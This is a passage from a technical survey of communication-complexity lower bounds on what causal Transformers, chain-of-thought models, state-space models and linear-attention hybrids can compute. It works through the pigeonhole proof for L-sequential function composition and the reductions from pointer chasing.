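This network has polylogarithmic bandwidth, so the function is easy for causal Transformers when each copy of an entry is a separate token. The lower bound carries over if all t copies of an entry share one token, because a prompt whose copies agree is then equivalent to a prompt for the original task. This requires an enormous vocabulary, since each token represents t numbers. As this example shows, repeating information in a prompt can remove the difficulty created by its order.

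### Tasks with many valid outputs

Earlier work on shallow quantum circuits suggested a different kind of task, the *relational problem*, in which an input can have several valid outputs and the solver needs to produce only one of them. Bravyi, Gosset and König proved in 2018 that these circuits can solve a relational problem that comparable classical circuits cannot. In the known examples, the outputs are about as long as the inputs.

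Arunachalam and colleagues explain why such tasks do not suit the communication method. If the output is about as long as the input, the players who produce it hold long parts of the input and may therefore receive long messages. They can then learn enough about the rest of the input to solve the task directly, which leaves no useful range of bandwidths in which the task is hard. In L-sequential composition, the player who answers holds a single token, so the others can send only a few bits at a time. The obstacle is the length of the outputs rather than their number. Arunachalam and colleagues leave open whether a more artificial relational task could separate shallow quantum circuits from causal Transformers.

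## Proving that no short protocol solves the task

A lower bound for L-sequential composition has to rule out every protocol, not only the obvious shortcuts. Chen and colleagues do this with a counting argument that relies on the pigeonhole principle throughout. Their communication theorem is:

*No deterministic protocol in the autoregressive communication model solves L-sequential function composition in L epochs if each reply has at most 2Hdp bits per token of the requester.*

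The players can simulate a causal Transformer one layer per epoch, so the theorem also applies to Transformers. For every L ≥ 2, an L-layer causal Transformer with bandwidth Hdp of at most n^(2^(−4L)) fails on at least one prompt of n tokens. The exponent is 1/256 for two layers and 1/4,096 for three.

These exponents are round figures. The table sizes give about 1/112 for two layers. For three and four layers, the prompt has about (323Hdp)^880 and (16,384Hdp)^7,024 tokens, which gives exponents close to 1/880 and 1/7,024. Ye and colleagues reused the same sizes in 2026 and stated a smaller exponent, 2^(−4L−2), which covers bandwidths as low as 2. The sizes support 2^(−4L) once the bandwidth is at least 9.

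The number of layers L may grow with n, but only very slowly. Chen and colleagues assume a precision of at least log₂ n, so the theorem is nontrivial only when n^(2^(−4L)) is larger than log₂ n. This limits L to about ¼ log₂ log₂ n.

### Tables that the replies do not distinguish

The pigeonhole proof for INDEX finds two tables for which Alice sends the same message. In the autoregressive model, several players send replies over several epochs, and each reply also depends on what the requester holds. A proof in this model must therefore find a large set of tables that lead to the same replies for many different inputs of the other players.

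Choose a number ℓ from 2 to L and divide the players into two groups. The early players, ℓ to L, hold the beginning of the prompt. The late players, −1 to ℓ − 1, hold the rest, and they learn about the early players' tables only through replies. An *indistinguishable decomposition* at ℓ consists of two sets:

- **Z** contains inputs for the late players. To form it, choose some possible inputs for each late player and allow every combination of them. Player −1 keeps all possible queries.
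- **R** contains inputs for the early players, that is, combinations of the tables z_ℓ, …, z_L.

The two sets must be such that, for each member of Z, the early players' replies to the late players in the first ℓ epochs are the same whichever member of R the early players hold. The replies may differ from one member of Z to another. So after ℓ epochs, the late players know only that the early players' tables belong to R.

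Suppose a correct protocol has such a decomposition at ℓ = L. Then R is a set of tables for player L alone, and the protocol ends after epoch L. For any member of Z, player −1 finishes in the same state for every table in R, and therefore gives the same answer. The correct answer is z_L(w_{L−1}, i_{L−1}), so all tables in R must have the same value at this entry.

This applies to many entries at once, because the intermediate value i_{L−1} does not depend on w_{L−1}, the last part of the query, and Z contains every query. So if the inputs in Z can produce V different values of i_{L−1}, each one occurs with all n_{L−1} values of w_{L−1}, and all tables in R agree at n_{L−1}·V entries. Only a small fraction of all tables can agree at that many entries, so if R is a larger fraction, no such protocol exists.

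For example, suppose the last table has 8 entries, one for each combination of 2 query values and 4 intermediate values, and each entry is a number from 1 to 8. There are 8^8 = 2^24 such tables. If the inputs in Z produce 3 of the 4 intermediate values and the protocol is correct, the tables in R agree at 6 entries. The other 2 entries are free, so R has at most 8² = 64 tables. Suppose the replies player L might send, over all inputs in Z, total 10 bits. These bits have 1,024 possible settings, so at least 2^24/2^10 = 16,384 tables share one of them. Let R be these tables. Since 16,384 is more than 64, two of them differ at one of the 6 entries, and the protocol gives the wrong answer for at least one of the two.

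The proof needs a decomposition in which Z produces many intermediate values while R stays large. These aims conflict because a larger Z means more replies must be the same across R.

### The proof for two layers

For L = 2, players 2, 1, 0 and −1 hold the table F, the table G, the seed x and the query w, respectively, and the answer is F(w, G(x)). With K = (16Hdp)^8, there are K^4 queries and K^10 seeds, and G has K^10 entries while F has K^14. A reply has 2Hdp = K^(1/8)/8 bits per token.

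**Choosing the most common list of first replies.** In the first epoch, player 1's reply to player −1 depends only on G and w. For a given G, the list of these replies to all K^4 queries has 2Hdp·K^4 bits, so there are at most 2^(2Hdp·K^4) different lists. Let S be the set of tables G that give the most common list. By the pigeonhole principle, S contains at least a 2^(−2Hdp·K^4) fraction of all tables.

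For example, suppose G has 4 entries with values from 1 to 4, and there are 2 queries. Player 1 answers each query with one bit, saying whether G(1) is even for one query and whether G(2) is even for the other. Both entries are even in 64 of the 256 possible tables. These 64 tables still produce all four values, since G(3) and G(4) can be anything.

To keep many intermediate values, the proof restricts the seed to the numbers from 1 to K^8. It then selects K tables from S one at a time, so that each new table takes at least K^8/64 values on these seeds that no earlier table took.

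To see that the selection never gets stuck, suppose at some point no table in S qualifies. Fewer than K tables have been through the selection, and each took at most K^8 values. So every table in S maps the K^8 seeds into a set that consists of these old values and fewer than K^8/64 new ones, which is less than K^9 values in total. There are at most (K^10)^(K^8/64) ways to choose the new values and then at most (K^9)^(K^8) ways to fill in the entries. Without any restriction there would be (K^10)^(K^8) ways. The fraction of tables G that qualify for S is therefore at most

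(K^(10/64) · K^9 / K^10)^(K^8) < K^(−0.8·K^8)

But S contains at least a fraction 2^(−2Hdp·K^4) of all tables, which is far larger, so the selection continues until it has K tables. Together, these tables produce at least K·K^8/64 = K^9/64 values of G(x).

Now Z consists of all K^4 queries, K^8 seeds and K tables G. All K tables lead to the same first reply to player −1, but they may lead to different first replies to player 0. They do in the obvious protocol, because player 1 tells player 0 the value G(x).

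**Fixing player 2's replies.** The proof still needs many tables F for which player 2 sends the same replies. Each reply depends on F and on the requester's state, so the proof counts the states the requester could be in.

| Recipient | Epoch | What the reply depends on besides F | Cases | Bits over all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player −1 | 1 | w | K^4 | 2Hdp·K^4 |
| Player −1 | 2 | w, x | K^12 | 2Hdp·K^12 |
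| Player 0 | 1 | x | K^8 | 2Hdp·K^8 |
| Player 0 | 2 | x, G | K^9 | 2Hdp·K^9 |
| Player 1 | 1 and 2 | G | K | 4Hdp·K^11 |

Player 1 has few cases, but their replies are long because Player 1 holds K^10 tokens. The replies total less than 4Hdp·K^12 bits. The proof fixes the first epoch's replies to the most common choice, then does the same for the second epoch's. At least a 2^(−4Hdp·K^12) fraction of all tables F remains, and these tables form R.

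The late players' replies to one another must also be the same for every F in R, and they are, because a late player's state depends on F only through player 2's replies.

If the protocol is correct, all tables in R agree at K^4 · K^9/64 = K^13/64 entries. Each entry has log₂(K^14) bits, which is at least 448 even for Hdp = 1, so R contains at most one in 2^(7K^13) of all tables. But R contains at least one in 2^(4Hdp·K^12), which is a much larger fraction because 4Hdp·K^12 is much less than 7K^13. Two tables in R must therefore differ at one of these entries (w, v), where v = G(x) for some G and x in Z. With these inputs, player −1 receives the same messages for both tables, so its answer is wrong for at least one of them, which contradicts the protocol's correctness.

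The contradiction depends on the late query. Without it, the tables in R would agree at only K^9/64 entries, while player 2's replies to player 1 already total 4Hdp·K^11 bits.

### Why the second reply must not depend on G

In the second epoch, player 2's reply to player −1 depends on w and x but not on G. This is the reason for choosing tables G with the same first reply. After one epoch, player −1's state consists of w and three replies:

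- Player 2's reply is the same for every F in R.
- Player 1's reply is the same for all K tables G.
- Player 0's reply depends only on x and w, because player 0 did not yet know anything about G when they sent it.

So player −1's second request contains no information about which of the K tables player 1 holds, and player 2's reply cannot depend on G.

If this reply could depend on G, the proof would have to fix it in K^4 · K^8 · K = K^13 cases instead of K^12, with 2Hdp bits fixed in each. These cases produce at most K^13 entries at which the tables must agree, and each entry has log₂(K^14) bits. For Hdp = 131,072, the proof would fix 262,144 bits per case and gain at most 2,352. Changing the sizes of the sets would not help, because the number of bits fixed and the largest possible gain are both proportional to the number of cases. Using the same first reply for every G divides the number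 of bits fixed by K without changing the gain.

### Smaller tables for two layers

Chen and colleagues chose sizes that fit one formula for every depth. For two layers alone, the same argument works with far smaller tables. Write B = 2Hdp and let there be about B² queries, B³ seeds in Z, B tables G in Z, and B⁴ entries in each G. Then:

- The list of player 1's first replies has about B · B² = B³ bits, about as many as there are seeds in Z. The selection of tables needs it to have fewer.
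- Player 2's second replies to player −1 have about B · B² · B³ = B⁶ bits over all cases.
- Player 2's replies to player 1 have about B · B · B⁴ = B⁶ bits.
- The tables in R must agree at about B² · B³ · B = B⁶ entries.

The two sides of each comparison are nearly equal, and small margins in the exponents make each comparison hold in the required direction. The prompt has about B² · B⁴ = B⁶ tokens, so a two-layer causal Transformer fails on this version of the task even if its bandwidth is nearly n^(1/6). Three layers can still do it with polylogarithmic bandwidth. The exponent 1/256 in the theorem therefore comes from choosing convenient sizes, not from a limit of the method.

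### From one depth to the next

For more layers, the proof builds a decomposition at ℓ = 2, then uses it to build one at ℓ = 3, and so on up to ℓ = L. At each stage, Z contains all queries, x_0 seeds, and x_i tables for each player i from 1 to ℓ − 1, where

x_i = K^(8^(L−i−1))

For L = 2 these are the K^8 seeds and the K tables G. Two further properties hold at every stage.

*Z produces many values of i_{ℓ−1}.* The value of i_{ℓ−1} depends on the seed, the tables z_1, …, z_{ℓ−1} and the query parts w_1, …, w_{ℓ−2}. If every combination of these gave a different value, there would be (x_0 ⋯ x_{ℓ−1})·(n_1 ⋯ n_{ℓ−2}) values. The inputs in Z produce at least an 8^(−L(ℓ−1)) fraction of that number.

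*R is large.* It contains at least one in Δ_ℓ of all combinations of the tables z_ℓ, …, z_L, where

log₂ Δ_ℓ = 4√K · (x_0 ⋯ x_{ℓ−2}) · (n_1 ⋯ n_{L−1})

The first product stops at x_{ℓ−2}, although Z also contains x_{ℓ−1} tables for player ℓ − 1. The common replies make it possible to save this factor of x_{ℓ−1}. Chen and colleagues define Δ_ℓ with the second product ending at n_{ℓ−1}, but their calculations use all factors up to n_{L−1}, as does Ye and colleagues' definition.

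The step from ℓ to ℓ + 1 moves player ℓ from the early group to the late group and adds one epoch. It has four parts:

1. **Find a product set.** R contains combinations of z_ℓ with the tables of players ℓ + 1 to L. Choose x_ℓ tables for player ℓ and a set S of inputs for the remaining early players such that every combination of the two is in R. The chosen tables z_ℓ must also produce many values of i_ℓ.
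2. **Reuse the old replies.** For the first ℓ epochs, the replies to players −1 to ℓ − 1 are already the same for everything in R. They cost nothing more.
3. **Fix the new epoch's replies to the same players.** These replies do not depend on z_ℓ, so the proof counts cases without the factor x_ℓ.
4. **Fix the replies to player ℓ in all ℓ + 1 epochs.** Player ℓ has only just joined the late group, so the proof has to start from the first epoch. These replies depend on z_ℓ, but not on the seed, the query or the tables of players 1 to ℓ − 1.

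In the third and fourth parts, the proof keeps the members of S that agree with the most common replies. The set that remains after the fourth part is the new R.

### Three layers in numbers

For L = 3, the answer is z_3(w_2, z_2(w_1, z_1(z_0))). The tables z_3, z_2 and z_1 have K^110, K^106 and K^74 entries. There are K^36 queries, since w_1 has K^32 possible values and w_2 has K^4. The set Z will contain K^64 seeds, K^8 tables z_1 and K tables z_2.

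The decomposition at ℓ = 2 comes from the same argument as for two layers, except that players 2 and 3 both send replies. The largest loss comes from their second replies to player −1, which depend on the query and the seed and so have K^36 · K^64 = K^100 cases. At the end, R contains at least a 2^(−4K^100.5) fraction of all pairs (z_2, z_3), and Z produces at least K^72/512 values of i_1.

The step to ℓ = 3 reduces the set of tables z_3 as follows.

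| Part of the step | Cases | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the product set | – | 8K^101.5 |
| Third reply to player −1 | K^36 · K^64 · K^8 | 2Hdp·K^108 |
| Third replies to players 0 and 1 | K^72 and K^8 | 2Hdp·(K^72 + K^82) |
| Replies to player 2 in three epochs | K | 6Hdp·K^107 |

Since 2Hdp is less than K^(1/8), the total is below 4K^108.5 bits. The inputs in Z produce at least K^105/8^6 values of i_2, so the remaining tables z_3 must agree at K^4 · K^105/8^6 = K^109/8^6 entries. This is more than 10,000 times 4K^108.5, which gives the contradiction.

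If the third reply to player −1 depended on z_2 as well, it would have K^109 cases, and the cost would again exceed the gain. The proof avoids this by showing that no late player's state reveals z_2 after two epochs. Hold z_3 fixed and let z_2 vary among the K chosen tables. All these pairs are in R, so the replies that players −1, 0 and 1 received from players 2 and 3 in the first two epochs do not change. It follows, player by player, that nothing else changes either:

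- Player 1's state consists of z_1 and replies from players 2 and 3, so it stays the same.
- Player 0 also received replies from player 1, whose state stays the same.
- Player −1 also received replies from players 0 and 1, whose states stay the same.

Players in this model forget requests, so player 3's state is always z_3. The third reply depends only on the states of player 3 and the requester, so it cannot depend on z_2. This argument would fail if player 3 remembered the request in which player 2 sent the whole table z_2.

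The argument also shows why the proof needs R to be a product set. If R contained only pairs in which z_2 and z_3 had the same first entry, changing that entry in z_2 alone would give a pair outside R, where the replies might differ.

### Finding the product set

Finding a product set inside R is the most technical part of the proof. For L = 3, a table z_2 and a table z_3 are called partners if the pair is in R. The goal is to find K tables z_2 that have many partners in common.

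Simply taking the table z_2 with the most partners can fail. Suppose b₁ has the partners a₁, a₂ and a₃, while b₂, b₃ and b₄ each have the partners a₄ and a₅. Starting with b₁ leaves no other table that shares any of its partners. Starting with b₂ leaves a₄ and a₅, and b₃ and b₄ can then join it. Chen and colleagues find a good starting table in three stages, where Δ stands for Δ_2:

1. They discard every table z_2 that would add too few new values of i_2. A count like the one for G shows that such tables are extremely rare, fewer than one in Δ², so R loses almost nothing.
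2. They divide tables z_3 into separate blocks. The first block consists of all partners of one table z_2. The next consists of the partners of another table z_2 that are not yet in a block, and so on, as long as each new block contains at least one in Δ² of all tables z_3. When no further block is possible, every table z_2 has few partners outside the blocks, so the blocks contain nearly all the pairs in R.
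3. They choose a block in which the tables z_3 have, on average, nearly as many partners as in R as a whole. At least one such block must exist, because otherwise the blocks together would contain too few pairs. The table z_2 that defined this block becomes the first of the K tables.

In the example, the blocks are {a₁, a₂, a₃}, with one partner per table, and {a₄, a₅}, with three. The third stage selects {a₄, a₅}.

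The proof then repeats the procedure inside the chosen block until it has K tables z_2. Each round shrinks the set of tables z_3 by a factor of at most Δ², and over K rounds this loss adds up to the 8K^101.5 bits in the table above. After each round, the average number of partners is at least 1 − 1/K times its previous value. More than a third of the original average therefore remains after K rounds, so the rounds don't run out of pairs.

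The repeated loss of Δ² also explains why the sizes have to grow so quickly with depth. Each step multiplies the number of bits lost so far by 2x_ℓ, and the gain from the new table must exceed this larger loss. Chen and colleagues therefore make x_0, x_1, … shrink from each player to the next as K^(8^(L−1)), K^(8^(L−2)), …, down to K. The tables must be long enough to allow all these choices, so the prompt length is the bandwidth raised to a power that grows exponentially with L.

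### Deterministic protocols only

The theorem applies to deterministic protocols that are correct on every input. Ye and colleagues' extension has the same scope, and so does the bound that Arunachalam and colleagues derive from the theorem.

The restriction to deterministic protocols is mild for a single trained network, because its layers compute the same numbers every time they run on the same prompt. Language models often sample their output from a probability distribution, but the bound still applies to any network that gives the right answer the highest probability on every prompt. Player −1 could compute the distribution and announce the most likely answer, so the protocol would still be deterministic.

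The theorem leaves open whether small networks could be right on most prompts, or whether a random choice among many small networks could be right with high probability on every prompt. Allowing occasional errors makes a very large difference for testing whether two strings are equal, as the head that adds up random numbers shows. Such a difference is less likely for function composition, since INDEX remains hard for randomised protocols, but the proof by Chen and colleagues does not settle the question.

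The proof does not extend directly to randomised protocols because the sets it uses are too small. For two layers, Z contains only K of the (K^10)^(K^10) possible tables G, so a protocol could fail on every input the proof considers and still be right on almost all inputs. A randomised version would need a bound on average error, and the natural inputs to try are uniformly random tables, seeds and queries.

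With random inputs, the proof can no longer keep only the tables that lead to identical replies. The replies will depend a little on almost every table, so the proof would have to show that they carry little information about the entry that matters. Peng and colleagues do this for one layer, where a single message from Faye has to cover all entries of her table.

This is harder with several epochs. The saving in the deterministic proof depends on the late players knowing nothing about which of the chosen tables player ℓ holds. On random inputs they would know a little, and their next requests could pass this knowledge on to the early players. A proof would have to bound the total information that leaks this way over L epochs, for typical inputs instead of a few selected ones.

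The proof also gives no practical way to find a prompt on which a particular network fails. The failing prompt depends on the network's weights, because the weights determine which replies are most common. The pigeonhole principle guarantees that suitable tables exist, but following the proof to find them would require comparing the replies for more tables than any computer could list.

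## Chain of thought, recurrent layers and hybrid models

The theorem of Chen and colleagues covers causal Transformers that answer in one pass. If the model first writes intermediate tokens, or has some recurrent layers, the players in the simulation exchange different messages, so their communication must be counted differently. Several proofs for these models use pointer chasing, a two-player problem that takes little communication in k rounds but much more in k − 1.

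### Pointer chasing

Alice holds a table f_A and Bob a table f_B, each with N entries from 1 to N. They start from 1 and apply the two tables alternately, f_A first. After k steps, they must announce whether the final number is odd or even. If Alice speaks first and they have k rounds, they can take turns looking up the current number and announcing the next one. For N = 1 million and k = 10, this takes about 200 bits of communication.

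With only k − 1 rounds, someone has to send information about a table before knowing which entry matters. Papadimitriou and Sipser introduced the problem in 1982 and showed that two steps need exponentially more bits in one round than in two. In 1991 Nisan and Wigderson proved that a deterministic protocol with k − 1 rounds needs on the order of N − k log N bits. They also proved a lower bound of order N/k² − k log N for randomised protocols.

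Nisan and Wigderson also found a randomised protocol that saves a round cheaply:

1. The players use shared random bits to choose 10N/k positions. Each player adds the table entries at these positions to their first message.
2. They then follow the chain as before. When it reaches a chosen position, both players already know the next entry, so they skip a round.

Each step lands on a chosen position with probability 10/k, so all k steps miss with probability about e^(−10), or 1 in 22,000. If the chain returns to an earlier number, the players already know how it continues. The protocol uses on the order of (N/k + k) log N bits.

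Yehudayoff raised the lower bound to order N/k − k log N in 2020. For N = 1 million, this bound is trivial once k exceeds about 220, because k log N is then larger than N/k. Mao, Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Gadgetless Lifting Beats Round Elimination*, removed the subtracted term and proved a bound of order N/k + k. After each message, their proof restricts attention to a smaller set of tables in which some entries are fixed and the others are still almost random. The chance of a correct answer is at most about 0.54 plus 1.07·(k − 1)/N times the average number of fixed entries. To be right two-thirds of the time, a protocol must therefore fix about N/(8k) entries, and the number of fixed entries grows at most in proportion to the number of bits sent.

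*Pointer Chasing with Unlimited Interaction* (Fischer, Oshman and colleagues, 2025) points out that the "+ k" in this bound holds for protocols with exactly k − 1 rounds. If the players may also use fewer rounds, the argument gives only N/k. The paper restores the missing term by proving that the players need on the order of k log(N/k) bits even with unlimited rounds. For networks, k is usually small, so N/k is the term that matters.

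These bounds allow an error probability of up to 1/3, and the bound of order N/k holds even for uniformly random tables. The limits they imply are therefore stronger in one respect than the theorem of Chen and colleagues, which guarantees only a single failing prompt.

### How many tokens a single layer must write

With chain of thought, one attention layer can solve L-sequential composition, which L small layers cannot solve without it. Peng and colleagues asked how many chain-of-thought tokens one layer needs. In their task, the prompt lists the table of a function f, and the layer must apply f K times, starting from 1.

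To turn pointer chasing into this task, Alice and Bob combine their tables into one function on the numbers from 1 to 2N:

f(i) = f_A(i) + N for i ≤ N, and f(i) = f_B(i − N) for i > N

Each application of f crosses from one player's half of the table to the other's. For example, let N = 3, f_A = (2, 3, 1) and f_B = (1, 3, 2). The combined table is 5, 6, 4, 1, 3, 2. Starting from 1, repeatedly applying f gives 5, 3, 4 and 1, while pointer chasing gives 2, 3, 1 and 1. The chains differ only in the 3 added to values from Alice's table.

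The players run the one-layer simulation once for each token the layer writes. Alice sends her two sums for every head, and then Bob sends his. Both add the terms for the question and for the tokens written so far, and compute the next token. Both know the last token, so neither has to send an attention query. If the layer writes R tokens, the protocol takes 2R rounds and 2RH(d+1)p bits of communication.

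If 2R is at most K − 1, the pointer-chasing bound requires 2RH(d+1)p to be at least of order N/K. So R is either at least K/2 or at least of order N/(K·Hdp). These two quantities are about equal when K is of order √(N/(Hdp)), and the layer must then write on the order of K tokens. Writing one token per application is enough, so the bound is tight up to a constant factor at this chain length.

For much longer chains, the limit on rounds becomes weak because N/K shrinks. The bound of Fischer and colleagues holds for any number of rounds, so it still applies. Combined with the same protocol, it shows that the layer must generate at least on the order of K log(N/K)/(Hdp) tokens.

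This argument does not constrain a layer of realistic size. Peng and colleagues set K = √(N/(Hdp))/100 in their proof. At the earlier example's bandwidth of 131,072 bits, K reaches 2 only when the table has more than 5 billion entries. The reduction also covers only a single layer, because two layers would require the players to exchange far more than a few sums.

### Heads that read one token

*Ehrenfeucht-Haussler Rank and Chain of Thought* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2025) gives an exact count for hard attention, a simpler kind in which a head copies the token with the highest score instead of averaging over all tokens. The count holds even with unlimited dimension and precision, because a head still returns only one token of the prompt.

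For a given query, such a head in effect sorts all possible pairs of a position and a symbol by score and returns the first pair that occurs in the prompt. One can therefore describe the model by a decision tree in which each node makes one such query and the result determines the next node. The smallest depth of such a tree that computes a function is the function's *rank*. Ehrenfeucht and Haussler introduced rank in learning theory for yes-or-no functions. If each node makes H queries at once, the smallest depth is the H-head rank.

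Barceló and colleagues prove that the H-head rank equals the smallest number of tokens a layer with H heads must write. A layer that writes R tokens gives a tree of depth R, because the answers so far determine each written token. Conversely, a layer can follow any tree if each written token records the node it has reached. This may require a very large dimension, with at least one number per node.

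Pointer chasing also gives a lower bound on the number of tokens needed to apply a function t times. For each of the H heads, Alice announces the best pair of a position and a value among her tokens, Bob announces the best among his, and the better of the two is the head's answer. The players alternate who goes first, so Alice and then Bob speak for the first written token, Bob and then Alice for the second, and so on. Two consecutive messages from the same player count as one, so R written tokens take R + 1 rounds. There are N² possible pairs, so the protocol uses about 4HR log₂ N bits.

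If R were less than t, the players could finish within t rounds, even if the wrong player began. For fixed t, finishing within t rounds requires on the order of N bits, which is much more than 4HR log₂ N when N is large. So for any fixed number of heads and all large enough tables, the layer must write at least t tokens. One head of dimension six can do it with t tokens. It places each position i on a circle at an angle of i radians, so the entry at the wanted position gets the highest score.

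Communication arguments cannot prove every such bound. Barceló and colleagues also show that finding the position of the k-th 1 in a string of n bits takes exactly k written tokens for any fixed number of heads, if n is large enough. Two players who each hold part of the string can solve this problem in a single exchange. Each sends the positions of the first k 1s in their own part, about k log₂ n bits, and they merge the two lists. The proof therefore uses a combinatorial argument about the sorted lists.

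### What a recurrent layer sends

A recurrent layer reads the tokens in order and carries a state of fixed size from one token to the next. In a state-space model such as Mamba, the state h is a list of d numbers, and the token at position t changes it by

h → A(t)·h + b(t)

where the matrix A(t) and the vector b(t) may depend on the token but not on the state. (Here d is the size of the state, as these models have no attention heads.) Maps of this form, called affine maps, combine into a single map of the same form. With d = 1, suppose three tokens change the state by h → 2h + 1, h → h + 3 and h → 3h. Together they change it by h → 6h + 12. A player who holds these tokens can send the numbers 6 and 12 without knowing the state that comes in. In general, the summary of a block has d² + d numbers, however many tokens the block contains.

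*Limits of Deep Learning* (Zubić, Soldá and colleagues, 2024) used such summaries to bound a single layer. The prompt contains x, the table of g, the table of f and the query for f(g(x)), in that order. As in the proof for attention, Faye holds f and does not know g(x). She sends her block's map in (d² + d)p bits, so the layer fails if (d² + d)p < N log₂ N. The bound on its average error has the same form as for attention.

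A streaming algorithm could solve this prompt with on the order of log N bits of memory, because the information comes in the order in which it is needed. It could store x, replace it with g(x), and then replace that with f(g(x)). A state-space layer cannot do this, because its stored number does not affect how it processes the next token. The layer can use the number only in its output, which the next layer reads.

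### Several state-space layers

*On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* extends the bound to any number of layers. In the task, the prompt gives a starting value a and the tables of K functions in the order they are applied, and the answer is f_K(…f₁(a)…).

A model with K + 1 layers, a single number per state and precision of order log N can solve the task. Layer 1 stores a. As it reads the table of f₁, it outputs the entry at position a and 0 for every other entry. Layer 2 adds up these outputs to get f₁(a). It then selects an entry from the table of f₂ in the same way, and layer 3 stores the result. For example, let a = 2, f₁ = (3, 1, 2) and f₂ = (2, 3, 1). Layer 1 outputs 0, 1, 0 while it reads the first table, and layer 2 stores 1. Layer 2 outputs 2, 0, 0 while it reads the second table, and layer 3 stores 2, which is f₂(f₁(2)).

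For the lower bound, player i holds the table of f_i, and player 1 also holds a. In round ℓ, each player sends the layer-ℓ summary of their block to every player with a later table. Each player uses the summaries of the earlier blocks to compute the state that enters their own block, then runs layer ℓ on their tokens to get the inputs for layer ℓ + 1. Simulating L layers therefore takes L rounds, with messages of (d² + d)p bits.

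The players must send the complete map because they all send at the same time. If they sent the state itself, each player would have to wait for the one before. The messages would be shorter, but the protocol would take K rounds, and pointer chasing is easy in K rounds.

The proof then merges the players into two. Alice plays all players with odd numbers and Bob all those with even numbers. Whenever i is odd, f_i is Alice's function f_A, and otherwise it is Bob's function f_B, so the composition is a pointer chase with K steps. In each round both would speak at once, but they can take turns with little loss. Take L = 2 and K = 5:

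1. Alice sends her summaries for the first round.
2. Bob now knows everything about the first round. He sends his summaries for the first and the second round together.
3. Alice knows both rounds, computes the answer as player 5 and announces it.

Three messages replace a chase that normally takes five. In general, L + 1 messages are enough, each with at most K(d² + d)p bits. The last speaker must also play the last player, which requires K − L to be odd. The smallest K that satisfies this and leaves the players too few rounds is L + 3. The bound of Mao and colleagues then gives

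(L + 1)·K·(d² + d)p ≥ order of N/K

and for K = L + 3 it follows that d²p must be at least of order N/L³. So L layers with small states can compose L − 1 functions but not L + 3. The two theorems leave open what happens in between. The lower bound also covers models that err with probability up to 1/3.

### Why two players are enough here

The same merger fails for attention because the messages grow with the number of tokens the receiver holds, so Alice and Bob would exchange more than their whole inputs. A recurrent layer needs only one incoming state per block, and the length of the message that determines this state does not depend on how many tokens the receiver holds.

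This difference makes the proof much simpler than the one for causal Transformers. The tables can all have the same size, the prompt needs no late query, and the players can remember everything they hear. The proof can also use an existing theorem about pointer chasing instead of building sets of indistinguishable tables.

The count assumes that every entry of a long matrix product fits in p bits. This holds if the arithmetic wraps around at 2^p, as in some integer formats, because entries then never outgrow p bits and the multiplications can be grouped in any way. But with exact arithmetic, the product of T p-bit numbers can need about Tp bits. In floating-point arithmetic, grouping the multiplications differently can change the result, as it can for the sums in attention.

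The bound is also far too weak to constrain models of ordinary size. For a model with 10 layers, d = 1,000 and p = 16, d²p is 16 million. Even if the hidden constant were 1, the tables would need about 30 billion entries before the theorem applied.

The bound contains d² because each summary includes a matrix, whereas the state itself has only dp bits. Many practical state-space models use diagonal matrices, so each summary has only 2d numbers. For these models, the same proof shows that dp must be at least of order N/L³. *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* leaves open whether this stronger bound also holds for general matrices.

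### Writing after the prompt or during it

Chain of thought helps a recurrent model much less than it helps an attention model if the recurrent model writes only after reading the whole prompt. By then, all of the model's information about the prompt is in its final states, one for each layer. In the protocol, the last player computes these states after L rounds and can generate all the written tokens alone. This adds no communication, so the bound stays the same. But in an attention layer, each written token can query the prompt again, so the reduction of Peng and colleagues needs two new messages per token.

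The result is different if the model may write a token after each input token, before it reads the next. One state-space layer can then compose any number of functions with dp of order log N. The written token contains a copy of the state, so the layer's next change of state, which may depend on that token, can now depend on the state as well. A single layer can therefore imitate any deterministic streaming algorithm with up to dp bits of memory, using twice as many steps. The written tokens are lists of numbers that hold the whole state and an input token, so the construction does not directly apply to a model that writes ordinary words.

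Zubić and colleagues consider a third arrangement for a single layer, in which the written tokens precede the prompt and the layer rereads the prompt for each new token. R written tokens then correspond to R passes over the input, or 2R messages of dp bits. They conclude that the layer needs on the order of √(N log N)/(dp) written tokens to iterate a function. Choosing the length of the chain as Peng and colleagues do improves this bound to order √(N/(dp)).

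### Linear attention

Many recent models replace some or all of their attention layers with linear attention, which runs faster on long prompts. Instead of exp(q·k), the weight of a token is φ(q)·φ(k), where φ is a fixed function that turns a list of d numbers into another. The weighted sum of values then equals

φ(q) · Σⱼ φ(k(j)) v(j)

in which each term of the sum is a d × d matrix. The sum does not depend on the query, so the layer can keep it as a running total and use it for every later token. The layer is therefore recurrent, with a state of d² + d numbers per head. (The other d numbers are the running total of φ(k), which gives the total weight.)

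A player who summarises their tokens sends Hd(d+1)p bits. For the example layer with 64 heads, this is about 16.9 million bits, 128 times as many as ordinary attention uses for one query. But the player can send this message once for any number of queries, instead of sending a new one for each.

Ye and colleagues show how costly this is for a simple look-up. The prompt lists the table of a function f and then gives x, and the model must output f(x). Alice holds the table and sends Bob one state for each of L layers. By the pigeonhole argument for INDEX, L layers of linear attention fail if

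LHd(d+1)p < N log₂ N

Ten layers like the one in the example fail once the table has more than about 7.4 million entries. Writing tokens after the prompt does not help, for the same reason as with state-space models. A single layer of ordinary attention can find the entry with polylogarithmic bandwidth, because x can select it.

### Hybrid models

Several models, including Hunyuan-TurboS, Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear, interleave a few full-attention layers with many linear ones. Ye and colleagues prove that linear layers cannot make up for missing full-attention layers on L-sequential composition. A hybrid with L − 1 full-attention layers, each followed by 2^(3L²) linear-attention layers, fails on some prompt if its bandwidth is at most n^(2^(−4L−2)). For L = 2, the hybrid has one full layer followed by 4,096 linear ones, and the bandwidth bound is n^(1/1,024). Full attention alone needs only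 L + 1 layers and polylogarithmic bandwidth.

The proof extends the autoregressive communication model, in which replies flow only from the holders of earlier tokens to the holders of later ones. Each epoch begins with the usual requests and replies, which simulate a full-attention layer, and then has one extra round for each linear layer. In each of these extra rounds, player L sends a running total to player L − 1, who adds their own tokens and passes the new total to player L − 2, and so on down to player −1.

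The extra rounds add little communication because the players' messages don't depend on the receiver. To find tables that lead to the same messages, the proof has to fix a full-attention reply separately for every possible state of the requester. It has to fix the running total that reaches the late players only once, because that total depends only on the early players' tables. The A linear layers therefore add A·Hd(d+1)p bits in all. The number 2^(3L²) is a round figure that keeps this total below √K, where K is the base of the table sizes in the task.

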